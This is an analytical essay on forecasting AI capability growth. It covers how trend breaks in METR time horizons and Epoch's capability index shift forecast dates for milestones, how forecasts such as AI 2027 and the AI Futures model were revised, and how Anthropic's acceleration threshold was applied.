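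With enough breaks, the formula can also fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats such extrapolations as inherently uncertain and predicts a range of continuations instead of one best curve. A range represents the uncertainty better, but its width depends partly on the assumed frequency of breaks, so the problem of base rates remains.

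Forecasting capability over time is harder than forecasting in any of these tests, because the training method can change. Caballero and colleagues increased one quantity and kept the method fixed, but the companies changed their method in 2024, so even a perfect scaling law for GPT-4o would not have predicted o1's performance.

### Early signs and who could see them

Data other than the capability trend itself could give more warning. For the 2024 break, the best candidate was reinforcement learning's share of training compute. A small share would have shown how much room there was to scale up the method once it worked. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, but outsiders didn't know how much compute the project used or how well it worked. DeepSeek didn't publish the details of R1's training until January 2025, after every date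 usually given for the break.

RL's share of training compute was somewhat easier to see when forecasters began to expect a slowdown. In July 2025, well before the predicted date, xAI's chart for Grok 4 was a public sign that RL compute, one source of rapid growth, could not keep scaling at the same pace for much longer. The slowdown has not followed, so this accurate sign about RL compute was a misleading guide to the overall rate of capability growth.

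Planned chip supply is the easiest sign for outsiders to see, since companies announce large data centres years before they open and cannot easily hide them. It would probably give good warning of a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or money. But faster growth in training compute did not cause the 2024 speed-up or, according to METR, the one at Anthropic.

The kind of chip can matter as well as the number. At the end of 2025, at least one commentator argued that OpenAI lacked enough servers with the memory to run much larger models cheaply, and would get them later in 2026. The same commentator expected companies to go back to pretraining if RL gave diminishing returns. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but the fitted breakpoint is in February, earlier than this argument suggested. gw also thinks spare compute contributed, but considers delayed research equally important.

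OpenAI could see each model's pretraining loss during training, months before release. Outsiders got the figures in November 2026, nine months after the breakpoint that Cotra and Denain estimated. Raschka called the publication "great and rare transparency". OpenAI's chief scientist said the decision took some thought because the figures help competitors judge the company's position (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). The same concern could lead companies to delay publishing the next set.

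Even tracking the loss in real time would not have been a reliable way to detect trend breaks. It would have shown no signal during the 2024 break and a strong one in early 2026, when Techkoll reports no matching change in the ECI or METR's own index. The faster ECI growth since June 2026 might be a delayed effect of better pretraining, in which case the change in loss came a few months before it, but one such episode is not enough to tell.

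**Results inside laboratories** show a break earlier than public scores do, but only by the time between a model's first tests and its release. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The preview was early evidence that the gains from o1 were continuing, but the faster trend had already begun. Outsiders waited much longer to learn of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's estimate, which used unreleased models, came out in November 2026, 13 months after the faster period began.

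The amount of research that AI performs should be the best early sign of a speed-up caused by AI, but the public evidence before October 2025 suggested the opposite. METR's trial from earlier that year had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By February 2026, METR had evidence that newer models sped developers up, but its trial method was running into problems. METR's notes on AI's part in research, including a study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, date from April 2026 onwards.

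More figures arrived that year, but they didn't make the sign much easier to interpret. In July, METR (2026) compared the fourfold productivity boost that Anthropic's staff reported with a roughly twofold boost from its own survey work and an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic staff merged. It warned that code is hard to convert into research progress. In Anthropic's own survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Thomas Kwa of METR argued from the eightfold figure that, under standard economic assumptions, individual researchers' productivity had plausibly more than doubled. Even after METR's much deeper assessment in November, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had cited no decisive evidence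 for AI's part in the gain.

### What forecasters expected before o1

In the summer of 2024, the recent trend gave little reason to expect faster growth. The best model's score from Epoch AI had risen from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or 3 points a year. Extending that rate for two years gives 136 for June 2026, while Epoch AI's longer pre-break trend of 8.3 points a year gives about 146. The actual score was 162.5. Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

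Some people expected a large gain from longer reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that models were using only hundreds of tokens on problems where they might one day use millions. He thought a modest amount of RL might teach them to plan and correct their own mistakes, and that the gain could be as large as that from a thousand times more pretraining compute. He wrote this three months before o1 was released, and he described the mechanism well. But he counted such gains as part of rapid progress up to 2027 and did not forecast when the slope would change.

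A more exact forecast date would have been hard to score. Epoch AI places the breakpoint for the ECI five months before o1's release and the breakpoint for METR's time horizons a month after it, so a forecast of "September 2024", when o1 was released, would have been late on the first measure and early on the second.

### Forecasts that growth would fall back

After o1, forecasters could reason about a specific cause of faster progress, the growth of RL training. Ege Erdil correctly predicted that progress would speed up in 2025, partly because RL budgets were still small. Over the following year, others predicted from the same small budgets that progress would slow once RL caught up with the rest of training. Ryan Greenblatt expected a milder slowdown towards the old pace, while a METR researcher expected the faster trend to predict future progress better than the old one. The table includes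 the main forecasts of both kinds.

| Forecast | When | What it predicted | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 | RL compute would stop growing tenfold every few months by about 2026 | Unknown, because companies do not publish the figures |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Progress would "feel relatively steady for the next year or two", with time horizons doubling about every 170 days | Too slow so far |
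| METR researcher | Around August 2025 | Future models would fit the recent four-month doubling time better than the long-run seven months | Right so far |
| Ord | October 2025 | The cheap gains from RL would end after about another tenfold increase in compute | Unknown for RL, but overall growth has not slowed |
| LessWrong post | Early 2026 | Models would "likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027" | Wrong for 2026, open for 2027 |

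METR's later measurements suggest faster growth than Greenblatt forecast. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer task suite. Doubling every 170 days from its release would give just under 10 hours by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR estimated that model's horizon at at least 16 hours. The miss is not large, because the measurement is rough at that length.

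The ECI is a better test of the predicted slowdown because it covers the rest of 2026. The best score in December 2025 was 155.1. If growth had immediately fallen back to 8.3 points a year, the record in early November 2026 would have been about 163. The actual record was 174, above even the faster trend.

The reasoning behind the slowdown forecasts may still have been sound. RL could have become a weaker source of growth in 2026, as Ord and Epoch AI expected, while better pretraining and AI's help with research more than made up for it. To predict a lower overall slope, a forecaster had to know both that RL's contribution would shrink and that nothing else would grow to replace it. Forecasters had much better evidence for the first than for the second.

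The LessWrong post allowed that progress might speed up instead if models became useful enough for research. It suggested that AI might double the pace of companies' research by early 2028 if the recent trend continued. METR's estimate for Anthropic reached about double by October 2026, more than a year earlier, though METR was measuring model progress as a whole. Greenblatt also expected AI to have some effect in 2026, but a much smaller one than METR found. These forecasts were right about the cause and direction of the change, but it came sooner or was larger than predicted.

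Forecasters were also reacting to recent results. Greenblatt considered very fast progress plausible at the start of 2025, then lowered the estimate in August after GPT-5 was close to the existing trend. This was a reasonable response to the evidence, but it meant that expectations of rapid growth were falling two months before the faster period at Anthropic began.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

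The most carefully worded forecasts come from a pilot study that METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published in August. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with very good records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

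Effective compute combines larger training runs with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question's measure for comparing models was their economic value, as judged by a hypothetical panel of experts. Pretraining loss would have been a simpler measure, but it leaves out the gains from reasoning.

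The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that improvements after pretraining were the most likely to speed up. METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The forecasts would have changed little if AI beat people at the day-long research tasks in RE-Bench, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

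The question stays open until the end of 2028. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic does not settle it, because the estimate covers only one company and uses a later baseline, from March 2024. Since June 2026, the whole frontier has advanced on the ECI at more than three times its pre-2024 pace. If equal gains on the index meant equal multiples of effective compute, which nobody has established, that pace would have to last about two years for the question to resolve yes. Both medians now look somewhat low, but a few months of fast growth are not enough to call them wrong.

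Even the final outcome will be a weak test of the forecasters, because one result cannot show whether either group is generally good at judging such questions. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the acceleration happens, a forecast of 20% will score 0.64 and one of 8% will score 0.85. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and 0.006. The samples were also small, and METR found signs that participants had understood the definitions differently.

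OpenAI's chief scientist has since made a prediction that covers cause, direction and date. According to Lorica's summary, AI could help to produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, like the recent one in mathematics, as early as 2027. Fast capability growth in 2027 would support the prediction. But "could" and "as early as" make it compatible with almost any outcome, and it gives no growth rate to check it against.

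## What a break does to the forecast date of a threshold

Forecasters have rarely predicted when a trend would break, so anyone who extends a trend needs to know how far off the forecast date will be if the slope changes. The error depends on how far away the threshold is and when the slope changes. The effect is easiest to see with a fixed threshold, such as the 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours) that Kwa and colleagues chose.

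### From a doubling time to a date

If the best horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches the threshold $H^*$ after

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

months. Kwa and colleagues put the best horizon in February 2025 at around 50 minutes. A working month is 200 times as long, which takes 7.65 doublings, so each extra month of doubling time delays the threshold by 7.65 months.

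Now suppose the doubling time changes from $d_1$ to $d_2$ after $\tau$ months. The horizon has doubled $\tau/d_1$ times by then, and the remaining doublings happen at the new rate:

$$T = \tau + d_2\left[\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right) - \frac{\tau}{d_1}\right]$$

| Doubling time after February 2025 | Months to the threshold | Threshold date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 53.5 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | 30.6 | September 2027 |
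| 3.5 months | 26.8 | May 2027 |
| 3.5 months for two years, then 7 | 29.5 | August 2027 |

If growth returns to the old rate after two fast years, this delays the threshold date by less than three months, because the horizon has already completed almost seven of the 7.65 doublings it needs. If growth returned to the old rate after one fast year, the threshold date would be August 2028. With these two rates, each month of fast growth brings the date forward by exactly one month.

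Slowdowns move the date more than speed-ups do. Suppose a horizon doubles every seven months for a year and then changes pace, when the threshold is still 42 months away on the original trend. If the doubling time halves, the threshold comes 21 months sooner, but if it doubles, the threshold comes 42 months later. A forecaster who thinks the two changes equally likely should therefore expect a later date, on average, than the straight line implies.

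Errors in the starting level move the forecast date less than errors in the growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a plausible systematic error in the human times changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That moves the date by about eight months at the old rate and about four months at a 3.5-month doubling time. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which moves the date by four months at most.

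### Thirteen months of results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 13 months after the starting point. The table compares, in hours, METR's estimates for that model and three earlier ones with the formula's results for each doubling time.

| Model | Months elapsed | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 3.5-month doubling | METR, old suite | METR, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
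| GPT-5 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 7.4 | | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | 13 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 10.9 | | at least 16 |

The forecast based on a seven-month doubling time was too low every time, by a factor of more than five in the last comparison. It would have been even lower if it had started from the long-run trend, because its starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of February 2025, was already above that trend.

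The starting figure came from the old task suite and the last two estimates came from the new one, which gives recent models longer horizons. But the seven-month forecast had failed before METR changed suites, since Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was 2.4 times as long as forecast. The old suite could not have reliably tested the forecast for the later models, because most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report.

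The four-month forecast was much closer, and it is unclear whether it was too low. Barry's harshest corrections cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 5. The same proportional cut would leave Mythos Preview at about 7 hours, slightly below the four-month forecast but more than twice the seven-month one.

### What an error band leaves out

Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days for the long-run doubling time. Reaching the threshold takes 7.65 doublings, so this interval implies a date between September 2028 and May 2030. Among models released since 2024, the doubling time has been around 90 to 110 days, well below the interval.

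METR's interval correctly shows how precisely the data determine the average slope from 2019 to 2025. But METR fits only straight lines to its resampled data, so the interval doesn't allow for a future break. More data from the same period would narrow the interval without making a break any less likely.

The two kinds of uncertainty also grow differently. If the slope is constant but uncertain, the error in the forecast level grows in proportion to the time $t$ since the forecast. Now let breaks arrive at random, $\lambda$ a year, each changing the slope by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A break at time $u$ has $t-u$ years in which to push the curve off course, so the variance it adds is $s^2(t-u)^2$. Adding up over all possible times gives

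$$\text{variance} = \lambda s^2\int_0^t (t-u)^2\,du = \frac{\lambda s^2t^3}{3}$$

The standard error from random breaks grows as $t^{1.5}$, where $t$ is the forecast horizon. Making the horizon four times as long multiplies this error by eight, whereas it multiplies the error from an uncertain slope by four.

To estimate dates, we start again from a 50-minute time horizon and a seven-month doubling time. We assume that breaks arrive once every seven years on average, roughly the rate in METR's record, and that each is equally likely to halve or double the doubling time. For simplicity, we allow only one break before the threshold.

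| Threshold | Months if nothing changes | Middle 80% of outcomes (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 23 | 21 to 27 |
| 40 hours | 39 | 29 to 59 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 54 | 36 to 88 |
| 2,004 hours (a working year) | 79 | 49 to 139 |

The possibility of a break hardly affects the forecast date for an 8-hour horizon. For a horizon of one working month, there is a 53% chance that no break comes early enough to change the date, which is then August 2029. If one does, the dates range from May 2027 to January 2034. The 80% range is more than four years wide.

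Even this forecast gives less than a 4% chance that the threshold arrives within 30 months, which is roughly when the recent trend would reach it. The forecast assumes that any break lies in the future, but the slope had probably already changed in 2024. By early 2025, forecasters were unsure of the current slope as well as the future one, and this uncertainty can produce two peaks in the distribution of forecast dates.

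Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 gives equal weight to doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months and thinks either could be off by 15%. The shorter doubling time puts the threshold between January and September 2027, and the longer one puts it between December 2028 and April 2030. The average is around the end of June 2028, which is outside both ranges. Reporting that average with an error bar would hide the disagreement and give a best guess that neither doubling time supports.

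A limit on spending can also put the possible dates in a forecast far apart. AI companies cannot multiply their chip purchases indefinitely, and continuing to do so after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. A threshold will be reached soon if the current expansion is enough to reach it; otherwise progress will slow, and getting there could take decades.

### A recent trend or a long one

A forecaster can respond to a possible break by fitting only recent models. Using METR's doubling time for models since 2024, instead of the one for the whole period, moves the forecast date of the threshold by about two years. With the 104-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found among 2024 models, the forecast date is April 2027.

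A short window adapts quickly to a break, but the result is unstable. ryan_greenblatt's estimate of 185 days for 2024 gives a date of January 2029, about 20 months later than the date from METR's figure for the same year's models.

Forecasters can also choose a value between the long-run trend and the recent one. When Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of 2026, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A four-month doubling time from Opus 4.5 would have given 46 hours, so Cotra gave less than a 20% chance that the recent trend would continue. GPT-6 Astra's reported one-week horizon, about 40 hours, is at about Cotra's 80th percentile.

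Both approaches still use a constant doubling time after the starting date. METR defends this choice on its page of current estimates. For models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in hours. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. These are good reasons for describing past growth with an exponential, but the fit provides little evidence of how long that growth rate will last.

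### AI 2027 and a curve that keeps steepening

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes $d$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $q$, then $N$ doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-(1-q)^N}{q}$$

With $d$ at 4 months and $q$ at 10%, the horizon reaches a working month after 22 months instead of 31. It becomes infinite after $d/q = 40$ months, regardless of the starting horizon $H_0$ or the threshold $H^*$. The long-range forecast therefore depends almost entirely on an early estimate of how fast doublings are shortening.

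Some steepening is plausible. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier. An AI that could do everything people can do, at any length, would also have an infinite horizon on this measure. Neither point shows that the steepening had begun by 2025 or how strong it would be.

The first results looked bad for the *AI 2027* scenario. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which showed 4 hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. The commenter was right about 2025. Even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

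*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared other predictions in *AI 2027* with events. In February 2026, it estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the preliminary estimate to 75%, which would move the start to about August 2027 and the end to December 2028.

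Naam finds a much larger gap at an 80% success rate. The scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. That is almost seven doublings, or two years of progress at a 3.5-month doubling time. Part of the gap may come from the difference between benchmark tasks and messy company work, but the scenario is meant to forecast the automation of real research, so that difference matters for its dates.

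### The AI Futures model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced the simple curve with a larger model in December 2025. The model relates the time horizon to effective compute and accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The project's median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months, between the doubling times of the long-run and recent trends.

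| Forecast of an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change partly to METR's new task suite and to three new models that had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months.

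Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Assuming simple exponential growth from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, reaching three working years takes 68 months with the old doubling time and 49 with the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year saves another six months, bringing the total to 43.

That calculation ends in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. The difference comes from the model's other assumptions, including how much easier later doublings become and how much AI helps with research, so two people who agree on the current slope could still disagree about the date by years.

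The authors acknowledged this in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20:

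$$T = 5\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

This gives May 2028. The threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the slope is no easier to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 2 months, or 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being above the company's trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027.

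The August forecasts combined this method with time horizons and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but their individual ranges were still very different.

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
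| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, while the late ones are 40 years apart. If an Automated Coder arrives soon, progress will have roughly followed the present trend, which leaves little room for the early dates to differ. A late arrival requires progress to slow, and it could slow by almost any amount.

METR's November estimate that AI was causing most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic led to another revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, in 2027. Before this revision,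 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Part of this revision does not depend on a feedback loop. Extending the recent rate with no further acceleration gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the full model many times and keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Keeping only those that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates.

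The filtered result deserves less weight than the straight line. It keeps only the small share of the model's runs that are consistent with a number METR itself considered very uncertain. A forecaster who allows for that uncertainty should also keep some of the slower runs. The fact that so few runs fit the number does show that a forecast range covering decades can still be too narrow for the next three months.

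In February, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's notes. This milestone differs from both an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the gap between 2032 and 2027 is not only a disagreement about speed. Using fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, but it doesn't show when a slope will change.

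### When the threshold is itself a change of slope

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect capability gains at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

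A straight-line forecast never reaches a threshold defined as a speed-up, because its slope never changes. Only a forecast that includes a break or a steepening curve can give a date. The result also depends on the baseline. On the public ECI, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before the 2024 break and by 15.5 after it. Against a pre-2024 baseline, the speed-up that came with reasoning models would therefore have seemed nearly enough to meet the threshold. Using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline avoids this, but each speed-up then increases the growth rate needed to reach the threshold the next time.

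Growth on Anthropic's internal index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The bar for a doubling would therefore be about 30. METR's 95% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, so 2 is well inside it. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

If scores scatter by 2 points and a new record comes every two months, it would take about 18 months of new releases to distinguish growth of 28.5 points a year from growth of 30, by the rule of thumb for detecting a slope change. The slope could easily change again in that time.

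This makes the dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report less surprising. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but the two disagreed about whether a figure estimated to be close to 2 was above or below it. They had also disagreed in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low.

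Anthropic's position then changed within days. It amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 6 November Cotra judged from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the two documents that followed. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in a second amendment to the prospectus that the company had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

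Zinner points out that the statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for either observation or expectation, with good reason, since a company that waited for conclusive measurements could spend more than a year at the faster pace before it acted. But outsiders cannot check an expectation about unreleased models.

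Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point is the same amount of improvement. This undermines any threshold defined as a doubled slope, but it affects a threshold set at a fixed level less, because stretching part of the scale changes the shape of the curve but not the day on which a model first passed a given mark.

### What holds at any plausible slope

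The best argument for extrapolation is that some conclusions don't depend on getting the slope exactly right. Starting from the February 2025 level, any doubling time between 3.5 and 7 months puts month-long software tasks within reach before the end of 2029. Kwa and colleagues predicted this would happen within five years, and their prediction holds whether we use the growth rate from before or after the 2024 break.

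The forecast is also fairly robust to errors in the measured level of models' horizons. If the true horizons were a tenth of the measured ones, models would need another 3.3 doublings to reach the threshold. Even at the old rate, they would reach it in July 2031.

By April 2026, the range of forecast dates had narrowed, because the doubling time matters less when fewer doublings remain. From 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away, which takes until about April 2027 at a 3.5-month doubling time and March 2028 at seven months. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 7 hours, the old seven-month doubling time gives December 2028.

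For the threshold to stay out of reach until 2035, the doubling time would now have to lengthen to between 23 and 31 months, more than three times the long-run average. A severe chip shortage or a deliberate pause might do that. The AI Futures forecasts explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and METR's past data contain no example of one from which to estimate its effect.

Some evidence also supports treating the remaining doublings as comparable steps. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except in a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A forecast that starts at 50 minutes avoids that stretch, unless its slope comes from 2024. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues to 167 hours, because so few tasks are longer than eight hours.

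The conclusion is much less certain for ordinary work inside a company. At 80% success, Naam's extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. That gap is five doublings, which delays the forecast date by about 18 months if horizons double every 3.5 months, or 35 months if they double every seven. The delay will be longer if the gap keeps growing, as it did between June and October 2026.

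It may even be hard to tell when models reach the threshold on METR's kind of task. The old suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing several people on each of a few dozen month-long tasks would take years of paid work. At the recent pace, the best model's time horizon could double several times before METR had the results.
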